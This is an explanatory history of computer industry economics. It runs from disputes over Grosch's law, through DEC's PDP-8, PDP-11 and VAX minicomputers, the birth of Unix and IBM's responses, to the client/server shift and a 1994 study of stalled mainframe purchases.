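Researchers could get different exponents from the same data, partly because they could run the regression, the procedure that fits the line, in either direction. Predicting cost from power minimizes the errors in cost, while predicting power from cost minimizes the errors in power. The two lines coincide only if every computer lies on them. Otherwise the second method gives a lower exponent, equal to the first method's exponent multiplied by the share of the variation that the line explains. For the four invented machines, the exponent is 0.93 by the first method and 0.72 by the second.

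Knight predicted cost from computing power. Predicting power from cost instead would have lowered the scientific exponent from 1.9 to about 1.7 and the business exponent from 2.2 to about 1.5, judging by the precision Knight reported and assuming about 120 computers in the final fit. Large machines would still have offered more power per dollar, but the business result would no longer have looked like a square law.

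Errors in measuring power could also make economies of scale appear where none exist. Suppose computers cost exactly in proportion to their true power, but their published speeds are unreliable. Within a narrow size class the true differences are small, so perhaps half of the variation in published speed is error. A researcher who predicts cost from published speed will then find that cost rises only as the square root of power, which is Grosch's law. Across all computers, the true differences are much larger than the errors, and the same researcher will find nearly constant returns. Ein-Dor's pattern could come from this effect alone, or from real differences between classes like those in the invented example.

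Mendelson's simulations assumed constant returns from the start, so *Grosch's Law*, a 1988 letter from an economist to the journal that had published Mendelson's article, called the conclusion a tautology. The objection is only partly fair, because simulations can show that a method would indicate economies of scale where none exist. Whether real computers had constant returns can be settled only with data on prices and performance. Kang's and Barron's later results support Mendelson's conclusion for the 1980s, so it doesn't depend on the simulations.

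### Cheap chips

The main reason for the change was the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In the early 1960s, makers assembled processors from many separate parts, and a bigger machine spread the cost of its cabinet, power supply and control circuits over more work. Chip makers then roughly doubled the number of components on a chip every two years at little extra cost. Once a company had designed a chip, each copy was cheap to make, so a small processor that sold in very large numbers could cost less per operation than a mainframe processor that sold in hundreds. Economies of scale now came more from the number of identical chips a maker sold than from the size of each computer.

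By the early 1990s microprocessors cost less for a given performance than any other kind of processor, and research on Grosch's law stopped. Large computer installations, including those that train AI models, still save money, but The Shape of Code attributes the savings to bulk discounts and to spreading fixed costs over many systems.

Pricing may have hastened the change. Grosch admitted in Computerwoche that the law had held for decades partly because manufacturers used it to set prices. If so, IBM was charging more for small computers than production costs required, which left room for a new manufacturer to undercut it. Manufacturers did not publish those costs, so nobody can say how much of the law came from engineering and how much from pricing.

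### Staff, software and sharing

A processor's price per operation is only part of the cost of computing. Grosch defended the law by arguing that a cheap minicomputer runs out of work in under a second unless its owner adds memory, disks, printers and software, and that it is no longer cheap with these additions.

Selwyn had measured the other costs at 1,039 US government computer installations. Total operating expenses, including staff and supplies, rose with the hardware rent to the power of 0.77, so doubling the rent raised the total by only 70%. A central site could therefore be cheaper even if its hardware gave no more computing power per dollar. In that case, a site with ten times the computing power would pay ten times the rent but have only about 5.8 times the total expenses, roughly 42% less than ten separate sites.

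Selwyn drew the line through the averages of eight size classes, which makes the fit look better than it was. Within the smallest class, the standard deviation of expenses was larger than their average. The figures also date from the 1960s and leave out costs that fell on people outside the computing centre.

Sharing also added costs. Selwyn reported that in one time-sharing system then in development, the equipment needed for sharing would account for more than half of the hardware cost, and the software might cost $6 million. If sharing equipment made up half of the hardware cost, the ten firms' computer would cost $632,000 instead of $316,000. That is still less than the $1 million for ten separate machines, but with constant returns to scale the shared machine would cost $2 million.

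Most companies in Selwyn's day kept their own small computers anyway. Managers wanted control over the machine, worried about competitors seeing their files and needed urgent jobs to run first. Switching to a shared system also involved the same conversion costs as changing suppliers. Selwyn concluded that the evidence did not yet justify a regulated utility, and recommended removing obstacles to sharing, such as the telephone companies' restrictions on connecting private equipment.

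Only organisations that would otherwise have employed operators and programmers at every site saved on staff by sharing a central computer. A laboratory whose own engineers programmed and ran its computer had much less to gain from a central one, and it could not wait its turn when it needed a computer to control an experiment.

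## DEC's PDP-8 and PDP-11: small computers for laboratories and factories

The PDP-8 began with a problem in controlling a nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. Atomic Energy of Canada had bought a PDP-4, an earlier and larger DEC computer, to control the reactor, but converting the instruments' continuously varying voltages into numbers for it took elaborate electronics. According to Bell, Mudge and McNamara's *Computer Engineering* (1978), a history of DEC's machines by its own engineers, DEC staff visited in the winter of 1962 and decided that a small second computer could do this job. They wanted to design it in no more time than the special electronics had taken.

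That computer was the PDP-5, which first shipped in September 1963 and cost $27,000 with a terminal. The PDP-8 ran the same instructions about six times as fast for $18,000. DEC shipped the first one in April 1965, so the August date the IPSJ Computer Museum gives for the announcement is probably too late. The PDP-8 filled half a cabinet and could stand on a laboratory bench or inside another manufacturer's machine.

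### How DEC kept the price down

Gordon Bell, who helped specify the PDP-5's instructions, held that low cost was almost the only goal in designing a minicomputer. Much of the saving came from using short words. A word is the group of bits (binary digits) that a computer handles at one time, and the memory of the 1960s needed a tiny magnetic ring for every bit. A 4,096-word memory took 49,152 rings on the 12-bit PDP-8, 73,728 on the 18-bit PDP-4 and 131,072 on the 32-bit System/360. A hobbyist's history, *The Story of the PDP-8*, puts the cost of such memory at several dollars per character in 2009 money. Shorter words also needed fewer circuits in the processor. DEC considered a 10-bit design, but 10 bits can distinguish only 1,024 voltage levels, too few for Chalk River, while 12 bits can distinguish 4,096.

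Each basic PDP-8 instruction fit in one 12-bit word. Three of the bits selected the operation, so there were only eight kinds of instruction. One of them added, but none subtracted or multiplied. To subtract, a program reversed the sign of a number and added it. To multiply, it used a series of shifts and additions, unless the buyer had paid extra for multiplying circuits. Seven other bits held a memory address, enough to pick out one of 128 words. To reach the rest of the memory, an instruction had to point to a word that held the full address. These limits made the PDP-8 a poor machine for heavy arithmetic, but a program that checks a temperature against a limit and closes a valve needs little arithmetic.

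DEC also changed how devices connected to the processor. On its earlier computers, each device had its own cable to the processor, so every machine needed space, wiring and circuits for devices that the buyer might never add. On the PDP-5 and PDP-8, the devices shared one set of wires, called a bus, so a laboratory with one instrument paid for only one connection.

The PDP-11, a 16-bit computer that DEC introduced in 1970, took this further with its Unibus. The processor, the memory and all the devices shared the same wires, and each device had its own addresses, as if it were part of the memory. A program could read a thermometer with the same instruction it used to read a stored number, and other manufacturers could easily design equipment to plug in. But the Unibus carried only one transfer at a time, so a busy device could hold up the rest of the machine.

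As circuits became cheaper, DEC used most of the improvement to lower the price of the PDP-8 and relatively little to make it faster. These figures from *Computer Engineering* are for a machine with 4,096 words of memory and a terminal.

| Model | First shipped | Price | Memory words read or written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-5 | 1963 | $27,000 | 100,000 |
| PDP-8 | 1965 | $18,000 | 630,000 |
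| PDP-8/S | 1966 | $9,990 | 40,000 |
| PDP-8/I | 1968 | $12,800 | 670,000 |
| PDP-8/L | 1968 | $8,500 | 630,000 |
| PDP-8/E | 1971 | $6,490 | 760,000 |
| PDP-8/A | 1975 | $4,100 | 670,000 |

The PDP-8/S was an exception. It cost 45% less than the original because it processed each word one bit at a time, but it was about sixteen times slower and sold badly as a result. Grosch's complaint that cheap minicomputers need expensive additions was partly true, since a PDP-8 with twice the memory and a pair of tape drives cost $38,800. But a computer that ran one control program from its own memory did not need tape drives.

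### Customers who did not need IBM

Most computer users in 1965 never touched the computer. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a German computer museum, a programmer handed a stack of punched cards to the computer centre and collected the results hours later. A PDP-8 user fed in a program on paper tape, watched it run and got a result or an error message straight away. The work was noisy and laborious, but an engineer could correct a mistake and try again at once, and the computer could respond to an experiment in progress.

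IBM's business customers paid to keep using their existing programs and to get help when something went wrong. A physics laboratory that wanted to record spectrometer readings had no such programs to keep. Its staff would have had to write their own on any computer, so they gave up nothing by choosing DEC. Many of them could also diagnose a fault without a visiting engineer. DEC's early minicomputers came with little more than an assembler (a program that translates written instructions into the machine's code), a small operating system and some utility programs. This was enough for people who expected to write the rest, though it would have been useless to an insurance company.

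Compatibility started to matter to these customers once they had PDP-8 programs and instruments of their own, and this began to give DEC a smaller version of the hold IBM had on business users. DEC kept the same basic instructions through every model in the table. When it changed the bus on the PDP-8/E, it offered an adapter so that existing customers could keep their devices. By 1978 it had built about 50,000 machines in the family, compared with 50 of its first computer, the PDP-1.

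DEC also let other companies do much of the selling. An original equipment manufacturer, or OEM, bought minicomputers, added its own hardware and programs, and sold the result as a complete product, such as a circuit tester, a machine tool or a medical scanner. The computer might account for half the cost of the product, but the OEM installed it, trained the operators and repaired it. One sale to an OEM could lead to orders for dozens of computers, and DEC did not need to know anything about the OEM's field. Bell's website, *A Personal CyberMuseum*, credits this tiered market with creating new uses in control, communications, business records and word processing.

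This arrangement removed one of the conditions that Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs depends on. Laboratories and OEMs cared less than banks about software and support, so a new firm could win orders without matching IBM's spending in those areas.

### Ninety-two ventures

In 1968 several DEC engineers, including Edson de Castro, who had done the detailed logic design of the PDP-5, left to found Data General. They used newer integrated circuits to build a simple 16-bit computer and priced it below every existing product. DEC responded with the PDP-11, which was more complex and expensive but soon won back much of the market. By 1975 DEC offered several operating systems for it, each aimed at a different group of users.

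In 1984 Bell listed the American companies that had entered the minicomputer business. Ed Thelen's website reproduces the list as *91 US minicomputer company attempts from 1968 to 1982*, but it adds up to 92. Bell dated the rush of new companies to 1968 to 1972. The list leaves out military, European and Japanese computers.

| Type of entrant | Ventures | Grew quickly | Survived on a smaller scale | Stopped |
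|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that stayed independent | 49 | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| Start-ups that merged with larger companies | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Existing computer companies | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Companies from other industries | 25 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 92 | 7 | 15 | 70 |

About 8% of the ventures did well, 16% survived in some smaller form, and 76% stopped making minicomputers. Data General and Prime were the two independent start-ups that grew quickly. Start-ups that merged did better than those that stayed independent, but this may be because larger companies bought the more promising ones.

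The companies from other industries did worst. Many were manufacturers that needed computers for their own products and decided to make them, such as Cincinnati Milling, a machine-tool firm, and Foxboro, a maker of industrial controls whose talks with DEC in 1961 had produced the first sketch of a 12-bit machine. Bell thought that designing a computer distracted such firms from what they understood, and that those who bought a general-purpose minicomputer and added their own expertise did better. Hewlett-Packard was the one great success among the companies from other industries, which Bell thought was because its main business was already getting information out of instruments.

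The surviving minicomputer makers did well for a time. In 1973 GML Corporation's *Minicomputer Review*, a trade survey, counted over 35 American manufacturers selling more than 100 models. A year later a market research firm reported that nearly all of the ten largest makers were profitable and that most could expect to keep pre-tax profit margins of 20%. According to *History of Computer Communications*, only IBM made money consistently in mainframes.

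### Strategy or selection

Some evidence suggests that DEC succeeded by deliberately growing where IBM was weak. When Ken Olsen and Harlan Anderson founded the company in 1957, their investors made them leave the word "computer" out of its name and put off building computers. DEC first sold circuit modules, mostly to engineers, who were natural customers for its later machines.

The alternative explanation is selection. Many firms tried many things, most of those that competed directly with IBM failed, and the survivors were those that happened to sell to other customers. Someone who looks only at the survivors will see a strategy of avoiding IBM even if no firm had one. Bresnahan and Greenstein favour this explanation for the early firms.

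DEC's early history suggests that it had no policy of avoiding IBM. The company began designing its first computer only two years after its founding and shipped it in November 1960. It developed its control computers to solve problems that Foxboro and Chalk River brought to it. By the mid-1960s it was also building large time-sharing computers, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy. DEC seems to have followed its customers and its engineers' interests, which led it mostly to markets that IBM had left alone.

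Bell's figures are weaker evidence of selection than they appear. Selection could produce a failure rate of three quarters, but his list starts in 1968, three years after the PDP-8. By then it was clear that small computers for technical users could make money, and Data General's founders had already worked in the business. The list therefore shows that firms could deliberately enter an attractive market and still fail, but not whether the pioneers had chosen that market deliberately.

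### IBM's late reply

IBM did not sell a conventional minicomputer until the Series/1, which Bell dates to 1977, twelve years after the PDP-8. Its earlier small computers included the 1130 of 1965 for technical calculation, the 1800 of 1966 for process control, and the System/3 of the early 1970s for small businesses. According to IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American engineers, the usual account is that IBM leased such machines "simply as small computers" and ignored the minicomputer as a category.

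Bell suggested several reasons for IBM's late entry into minicomputers. IBM was busy with System/360 while the minicomputer was taking shape. It did not see at first how widely small machines would appeal, and it decided only in the late 1970s that departmental computing was not a fad. The government's antitrust suit may also have made it less aggressive. None of these reasons is enough to explain the delay alone. System/360 was well established by 1970, and the suit began nearly four years after the first PDP-8 and was still running when the Series/1 appeared.

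IBM's way of doing business may have mattered as much. Suppose selling to and supporting a customer costs $20,000, whatever the size of the computer. That is 4% of the price of a $500,000 mainframe and more than the price of a PDP-8. A firm organised to give every customer that much attention would lose money on small machines or have to charge more than their buyers could afford. This explanation fits IBM's decisions to sell the System/3 to small businesses, which needed the attention, and the Series/1 through OEMs as well as directly. Confirming it would require IBM's actual costs per customer.

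### What small research groups could do

As prices fell, the number of laboratories that bought a computer rose quickly, and each owner could decide what to run and when. The LINC, a laboratory computer designed at MIT in the early 1960s, cost $43,600, and only 50 were made. DEC's PDP-12, which could run both LINC and PDP-8 programs, cost $28,100 in 1969, and DEC built 1,000.

Small machines could also support groups of users. Bell's *Minicomputer Architecture, Description and Design*, from about 1971, estimated that a $50,000 minicomputer could serve about 16 people at terminals, or roughly $3,100 each, while a large time-shared computer cost about $50,000 per terminal. Users of the large machine got much more memory and software, so the comparison overstates the minicomputer's advantage. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Bell taught, the graduate student Adrian van de Goor worked with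 colleagues and DEC on TSS/8, a time-sharing system for the PDP-8, partly in reaction to the cost and unreliability of IBM's system for the 360/67. The university ran both systems, and TSS/8 cost about a twentieth as much per user. Bell also reported that a minicomputer program had come second in a computer chess tournament, although people expected chess programs to need a large, fast machine.

Unix is the best-known product of a small group with a small computer. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began work on the operating system in 1969. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues had been working on Multics, a time-sharing system for a large General Electric computer. Bell Labs was withdrawing from the project, and the group did not want to lose the kind of shared, interactive computing that Multics had given them. Ritchie recalled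 in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* (1980) that they spent much of 1969 lobbying for a medium-sized machine such as DEC's PDP-10, and that managers never agreed but never quite refused. He admitted that they had been asking Bell Labs to spend "too much money on too few people with too vague a ...".

Meanwhile Thompson had written a game, Space Travel, in which the player flew a ship around the solar system. It ran badly on the computer centre's mainframe and used about $75 of computing time per game. Thompson found a little-used PDP-7, an 18-bit DEC machine with a good display, and he and Ritchie learned to program it by rewriting the game for it. Thompson then used the machine to try out a file system that the group had designed on blackboards, and added a way of running programs, a text editor and a simple command interpreter. At first they prepared the programs on the mainframe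 and carried them to the PDP-7 on paper tape. Once they had written an assembler for the PDP-7, they no longer needed the mainframe.

The small scale made the system easy to change. Letting one program start another is central to how Unix works, and the group designed and built the whole scheme for it in a couple of days. The main operation took 27 lines of new code. Ritchie contrasted this with Multics, where one organisation wrote the command interpreter and another wrote the input and output software. Multics users had a clumsy way to send a program's output to a file, and nobody thought of making it simpler. Thompson controlled both parts of Unix and added a simple way to do this in about an hour.

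In 1970 the group asked for a PDP-11. It cost about $65,000, roughly a tenth of what they had requested before, and this time they promised something specific, a system for editing and formatting documents. The proposal still met resistance. According to Nokia's *Porting UNIX for its first commercial application*, two research department heads, Doug McIlroy and Lee McMahon, supported it, and Ritchie credits McMahon with finding the money. The processor arrived at the end of the summer but the disk did not come until December. Until then, the computer mostly listed the routes by which a chess knight can visit every square of a 6-by-8 board and return to its start.

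The finished system had half a megabyte of disk and 24 kilobytes of memory, of which users' programs got 8. In the second half of 1971, three typists from the patent department used it to prepare applications while the researchers kept developing it on the same machine. A faulty test program could crash the system for everyone. The patent department had also considered a commercial product, but that product could not number lines as the Patent Office required, and the department kept Unix. This success persuaded management to buy a larger PDP-11.

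Unix is a favourable example, since many other groups must have bought minicomputers and produced nothing that anyone remembers. Its developers had salaries from one of the richest companies in the world, the use of a mainframe when they needed one, and several years' experience of Multics, from which they took many of their ideas. A cheap machine could not have given a less experienced group these advantages. It did let the Unix developers start without permission, and their later request was small enough for a sympathetic manager to fund.

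In 1973 the group rewrote the core of Unix in C, a language Ritchie had developed for the PDP-11. Most operating systems of the time were written in assembly language, which tied them to one make of computer. Programmers could move C programs to another machine with much less rewriting, which made it easier to leave DEC as well as IBM.

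## DEC's VAX and IBM's replies: minicomputers enter business computing

By the mid-1970s many of DEC's technical customers needed programs too big for a PDP-11. Its 16-bit addresses let a program reach only 65,536 characters of memory at a time, so an engineering calculation on a million characters of data had to run in at least 16 pieces, and the programmer had to arrange the swapping between them. In October 1977 DEC announced the VAX-11/780, whose 32-bit addresses could refer to about 4.3 billion characters. It also had virtual storage, so the computer did the swapping itself. IBM had brought virtual storage to its main line five years earlier.

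The VAX was a supermini, a type of machine Prime had sold since 1973. DEC at first sold the VAX to the engineers and scientists it already knew. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Supplementary Materials for Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, judged that its hardware was not very different from the PDP-11's. The VAX had more capacity for simultaneous users, better disks and printers, and air cooling. DEC won business customers mainly with what it added around the machine over the next few years.

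### What DEC added for business users

Company departments had no engineers to repair disk drives and seldom wrote their own accounting programs, so DEC offered simple maintenance contracts, software tools and ready-made applications. Independent firms wrote more applications. Departments used these applications to edit and print documents, monitor cash registers and manage accounts.

DEC also kept the whole VAX range compatible, with one operating system, VMS. A branch office could start with a small model and keep its programs when it bought a larger one, as System/360 customers had been able to do since 1964. By 1985 the MicroVAX II had nearly the power of the original 780 at the price of a much smaller system, according to IDC's market report *View from the Valley* (1985). It could also run the many programs available for larger VAXes. IBM's smaller computers belonged to several families,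 including System/36, System/38 and Series/1, which could not run each other's programs or the mainframe's without conversion.

The common operating system made it easy to connect VAXes in one network, so a warehouse could look up stock on a head-office machine. The Los Angeles Times' *Digital Unveils 2 New Mainframe Computers* (1987) called this the biggest reason for DEC's success against IBM's minicomputers.

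Databases came from outside firms such as Oracle and Ingres, whose relational databases hold data in tables and let users ask for records by their contents, without knowing where the computer stores them. Bresnahan and Yin point out that Oracle offered a relational database before IBM did. Since neither Oracle nor Ingres depended on a single computer maker, customers could choose the best database and the best computer separately, and makers of each had to compete.

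IBM, Wang and others had tried to sell "small business systems" to small firms in the early 1970s. These included training, service and maintenance, which made them much more expensive than an ordinary minicomputer. DEC started with a cheap machine and added far less support than IBM gave its mainframe customers. Its new buyers were small and medium-sized firms, and divisions of large ones, whose workloads were too small to justify an IBM mainframe.

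### The theory of indirect entry

Bresnahan and Greenstein call DEC's route "indirect entry". A new platform first grows among customers whom the established platform does not serve, then moves into the established platform's market.

A hypothetical example shows why a newcomer does better this way than by building a platform for mainframe customers from the start. Suppose a platform costs $500 million to develop, each business customer brings in $100,000 of profit, and a mainframe customer must spend $150,000 to convert its programs. If the new machine is no better than the old one, the newcomer has to pay for the conversion and loses $50,000 on every customer it wins, so it cannot recover the $500 million by selling more machines.

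Now suppose laboratories, which have no mainframe programs to convert, have already paid the $500 million. Business software and a maintenance service cost another $50 million, and sales to 500 departments that have never had a computer cover that cost. Sales to both groups also pay for faster models. Once a new model saves a mainframe customer more than $150,000, that customer will pay to convert. Software firms also have less reason to wait, because thousands of machines are already in use.

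Bresnahan and Yin set out three conditions for this process. Customers' requirements must differ enough that the established platform does not serve some customers well, and those customers must spend enough to fund steady improvement. The two markets must also use similar technology, so that improvements made for one are useful in the other. Faster processors and larger memories met this last condition because both banks and laboratories could use them, whereas circuits for reading a spectrometer would not have helped a bank.

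The VAX cannot be an independent test of the theory, because economists developed it largely from the history of computers. The theory also does not predict how long the second stage will take. Bresnahan and Yin treat DEC's sales to departments as an interim step that brought DEC into office work but did not yet make it a competitor to supply large companies' central systems.

### IBM's choices

IBM could leave departments to DEC, sell them a cheap computer that ran mainframe programs, or sell them a cheap one that did not. The first option would have avoided harming mainframe sales in the short run, but DEC could have used the revenue to compete more strongly.

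A cheap compatible machine would have let companies with a mainframe run head-office programs in their branches, but they could also have bought it instead of a bigger mainframe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that IBM makes $400,000 on a mainframe upgrade and $40,000 on a compatible machine. If IBM takes 900 sales from DEC, it gains $36 million. Each customer that buys two compatible machines instead of an upgrade costs IBM $320,000, so 113 such customers would cancel the gain.

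An incompatible IBM machine would have put fewer mainframe upgrades at risk, because customers would have had to convert their programs to use it. But the need to convert programs would also have removed IBM's main advantage over DEC, and departments would have compared the two machines on price, features and ease of use, where DEC was strong.

The calculation changes if mainframe customers are about to leave for DEC anyway. IBM should then sell the two small machines, because it makes $80,000 instead of nothing. IBM had reason to hesitate while few customers were leaving. Bresnahan and Greenstein give three possible explanations for its weak reply and do not choose among them: IBM feared competing with its own products, its managers did not foresee the new market, or it was better off letting other firms open the market and entering second. The events fit all three.

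### The 4300 and the 9370

IBM's compromise was the 4300 series, a line of cheaper mainframes based on System/370, announced in 1979. Many small sites ran them with DOS/VSE, whose job control statements differed from those of MVS, the operating system on IBM's large mainframes. A company that used both systems therefore often had to change its programs to move them between the two.

The 4300 sold well as a cheap mainframe but was a poor answer to the VAX, partly because departments had nowhere to put it. *IBM 9370* (1987), a product report for computer buyers, describes one of the last models, the 4361, as too large for an office and needing too much power and cooling. IBM withdrew the 4361 from sale at the end of May 1987.

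Its replacement, the 9370, solved the space problem. One model, with printer and console, took up 14% of the floor area of a similar 4361 and needed 45% of the power and 60% of the air conditioning. Another edition of *IBM 9370* (1987) describes the series as IBM's first attempt to bring the full System/370 design down to medium-sized systems. IBM announced it in October 1986, priced from $31,000 to $210,000. Time's *IBM It's Not Easy Being Blue* (1986) reported that at least one company official privately called the machines "VAX killers".

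IBM could not ship the 9370 in quantity until the second half of 1987, and an analyst told Time that only the most loyal customers would wait. A bigger difficulty was that the 9370 ran mainframe operating systems, which IBM had written for sites with specialist staff. A department could now find room for a System/370, but still needed someone who knew how to run one. Compatibility made that worthwhile for a company with a mainframe at head office, but had little value for a small firm buying its first computer.

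Tech Monitor's *Forget about 9370's role as the VAXkiller, it's better than the AS/400* reports that more 9370s replaced other IBM systems (35%) than competitors' systems (22%), while 43% were first-time sales. Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude that the 4300 and the 9370 each earned a great deal of revenue, but neither dominated a group of business customers or lasted through several generations as System/360 and 370 had.

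### The AS/400

In June 1988 IBM introduced the AS/400, which had its own operating system with a built-in database and was not designed as a small mainframe. Firms without specialist staff could run it. It replaced the System/36 and System/38, which were popular with small and medium-sized firms. IDC had reported that the System/36 alone brought in over two thirds of IBM's 1984 revenue from small systems.

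The AS/400 was not compatible with IBM's mainframes, but it could run most programs written for the System/36 and System/38, some after recompiling (translating the original text of the program again for the new computer). This compatibility mattered to a distributor that had used a System/36 for five years, while mainframe programs were irrelevant to it.

IBM still sells a descendant of the AS/400, so the line passes the test of lasting through several generations. It was much less successful at winning customers from DEC. Early figures from the research firm Computer Intelligence, reported by Tech Monitor, show that only 22% of AS/400s went to sites without a System/36 or System/38, and many of those sites already had other IBM equipment. IBM had mostly protected its existing customer base, as it had with System/370.

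### Effect on mainframe sales

According to IDC's figures for 1984, IBM and DEC competed directly in only part of the market. The figures cover American manufacturers' worldwide sales and group computers by price and number of users.

| Class | Usual price | Users | 1984 sales | IBM and DEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $1 million | Over 128 | $16.1 billion | IBM 73.0%, DEC 0.5% |
| Medium (IBM 4300, larger VAXes) | $100,000 to $1 million | 17 to 128 | About $13.4 billion | DEC sold more machines, IBM took more money |
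| Small (System/36, PDP-11, smallest VAX) | $10,000 to $100,000 | 2 to 16 | $11.1 billion | IBM sold the most machines, DEC came second |

DEC had little presence in large systems. In the medium class, its shipments of larger VAXes rose by 61.7% in 1984, but IBM's revenue more than doubled, so DEC's revenue relative to IBM's fell from 85.8% in 1983 to 65.3% in 1984. The number of large American-made systems in use rose from 14,170 in 1980 to 18,150 in 1984.

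These figures give a rough upper limit on the sales that DEC's medium-sized machines took from mainframes. If IBM and DEC had shared the whole medium class, DEC's part would have been $5.3 billion. IDC attributed 52% of the class to commercial work, and that share of DEC's sales would be about $2.8 billion. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to mainframes, the loss would equal only 17% of large-system sales. The true loss was probably much smaller, because Data General, Prime, Hewlett-Packard and others also sold in this class and many VAX buyers could not have afforded a mainframe. The limit could be too low only if a dollar spent on a VAX often replaced several dollars of mainframe spending.

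In October 1986, Time reported that DEC was hurting IBM's mainframe sales because a supermini could do the work of a small mainframe, often for less. Three months later, IBM reported a 48.2% fall in quarterly earnings, while DEC had just reported a 98% rise. Part of IBM's trouble had another cause. IDC had predicted that large-system sales would fall by 15.5% in 1985 because customers were waiting for a new generation of IBM mainframes, as they had in 1981. But IBM's earnings were still falling at the end of 1986, so the wait for new models probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

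In January 1987 DEC targeted large companies directly with clusters of four or eight VAX 8700 processors that could serve more than 1,000 users. Chemical Bank in New York bought the first one. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that they expected the buyers to be DEC customers who had outgrown their machines, or companies that bought mainframes from IBM's competitors. They did not expect DEC to replace IBM, and a DEC vice president said the aim was "to gracefully coexist with IBM".

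Bresnahan and Greenstein find that minicomputers and mainframes competed only at the margin, and that the segments stayed stable through most of the 1980s. US mainframe sales last peaked in 1988, which supports this finding. But when a company put a new ordering system on a VAX in its warehouse, it kept its mainframe and perhaps waited another year or two to buy a bigger one. Nobody appears to have measured how often companies delayed mainframe purchases this way.

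## Networked microcomputers: the fall in mainframe sales and the end of the minicomputer

In the late 1980s most large companies had two largely separate kinds of computing. A mainframe or a department's VAX handled billing, payroll and customer records, which staff reached through terminals that did little more than display text and send keystrokes. Many of the same staff also had personal computers for letters and spreadsheets. Client/server computing joined the two. Personal computers, the clients, ran the part of a program that people used directly, and requested data and common work over a network from shared machines, the servers. The early servers were mostly workstations, powerful microprocessor-based desktop computers designed for engineers.

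### How small computers took on large jobs

Suppose 200 clerks each enter 20 orders an hour, and each order needs 60 responses from a computer. Most of these are for small jobs, such as drawing a form, spotting a missing postcode or adding up a total. Only three need shared data, to check the customer's credit, check the stock and save the order. A mainframe with plain terminals handles all 240,000 responses an hour. In a client/server system, the personal computers handle most of them and the server handles the other 12,000.

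The example makes the server look better than it was, because those three responses are the hard ones. The system must not let two clerks sell the same last item, or leave half an order on file if it breaks down midway. Mainframe software had been handling such problems for twenty years, but around 1990 the equivalent tools for servers were few and immature, and programmers who understood them were scarce and expensive.

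Users still had good reasons to want the change. A manager who wanted to know which salespeople were behind a fall in western sales had to ask the computer department, which often had a backlog of several months. People who had quickly answered small questions with a spreadsheet found this wait hard to accept.

### Divided control

IBM controlled how the mainframe platform developed. No company had the same control over client/server computing, partly because in 1981 IBM chose to buy the processor for its first personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. This got the machine to market quickly, but both suppliers remained free to sell to others. Compaq and many other firms soon made compatible machines, and in 1986 Compaq released a computer with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did. A program written for one compatible machine ran on the others, so customers'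 software tied them to Microsoft and Intel and hardly at all to IBM.

No single company controlled the server side either. Customers bought their databases from Oracle and its rivals, and most servers used some version of Unix.

| Part of the system | IBM mainframe | Client/server, early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | IBM | Intel in personal computers; Sun, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and others in servers |
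| Operating system | IBM | Microsoft on personal computers; versions of Unix on servers |
| Database | IBM and some independent firms | Oracle, Sybase, Informix and others |
| Network software | IBM | Novell and others |
| Assembly and support | IBM | Consultants such as EDS and Andersen Consulting, or the customer's own staff |

In their 1999 article, Bresnahan and Greenstein call this arrangement divided technical leadership. It greatly reduced the cost of entry because a database firm could spend on databases alone and rely on others for the rest, whereas a challenger to the System/370 had to match IBM's spending on everything in the table. Increasing returns still operated within each part, and Microsoft's hold on personal computers became as strong as IBM's had been on mainframes.

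In March 1987 IBM announced Systems Application Architecture, a set of common rules for screens, programming languages and communications that its mainframes, mid-sized computers and newest personal computers would all follow. A program could then move between these machines or run partly on each. This would have matched DEC's main selling point and made IBM's mainframe the natural server for a company's personal computers.

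Work on the plan took years because IBM's product families were incompatible with each other. The plan also linked only IBM's machines, and by then customers owned personal computers from dozens of makers. Its client software depended on OS/2, an operating system that lost to Microsoft's Windows after 1990. IBM could have offered its mainframe software on other firms' servers, but that would have made it easier for customers to leave the mainframe, and IBM did not commit to this for its most important programs until spring 1993.

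### The 1994 study of mainframe sites

Mainframe sales were falling by then, and most commentators thought this was simply because a microprocessor did the same work for less money. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) checked this explanation against what individual buyers did. It used annual surveys by Computer Intelligence, a market research firm that recorded the machines and software at about 14,000 American sites. The surveys provided usable records for over 10,000 sites, more than half of the country's mainframe users, in each of two periods. The first, 1984 to 1986, was before client/server computing, and the second, 1989 to 1991, was at its very beginning.

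An increase counted only if the site had more capacity in the second year than in the first and still had more in the third. The third-year condition mattered because sites often ran an old machine beside its replacement for months. Half of all increases in the number of machines had disappeared a year later.

| Share of sites with a lasting increase in | 1984–86 | 1989–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mainframes | 8% | 5% |
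| Mainframe processing power | 33% | 25% |

Judging by the earlier period, about a quarter of the expected mainframe expansions did not happen. The share of sites that cut their mainframe capacity hardly changed, so the fall came from sites that did not expand. Few companies ran important applications on client/server systems before 1993, so these sites had not moved the work elsewhere. There was a recession in the later period, but most computing budgets were still growing. Even after allowing for the recession, Bresnahan and Greenstein estimated that more than 1,400 expected mainframe projects did not take place nationwide. They concluded that buyers were waiting, and that IBM and its rivals had lost a large part of their new business before client/server systems could replace mainframes.

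That leaves the question of who waited. Each of the rival explanations predicts a different answer.

| Explanation | Sites that should have held off most | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | Sites of every kind, since all could save money | Mainly sites that valued extra mainframe capacity least |
| Better features | Those with complicated systems, whose users were unhappiest | These held off least |
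| Vendor lock-in | Those with little software from their mainframe's maker | No clear difference; if anything, the opposite |
| Cost of reorganising work | Those with simple systems, which were easiest to move | Scientific sites held off most |

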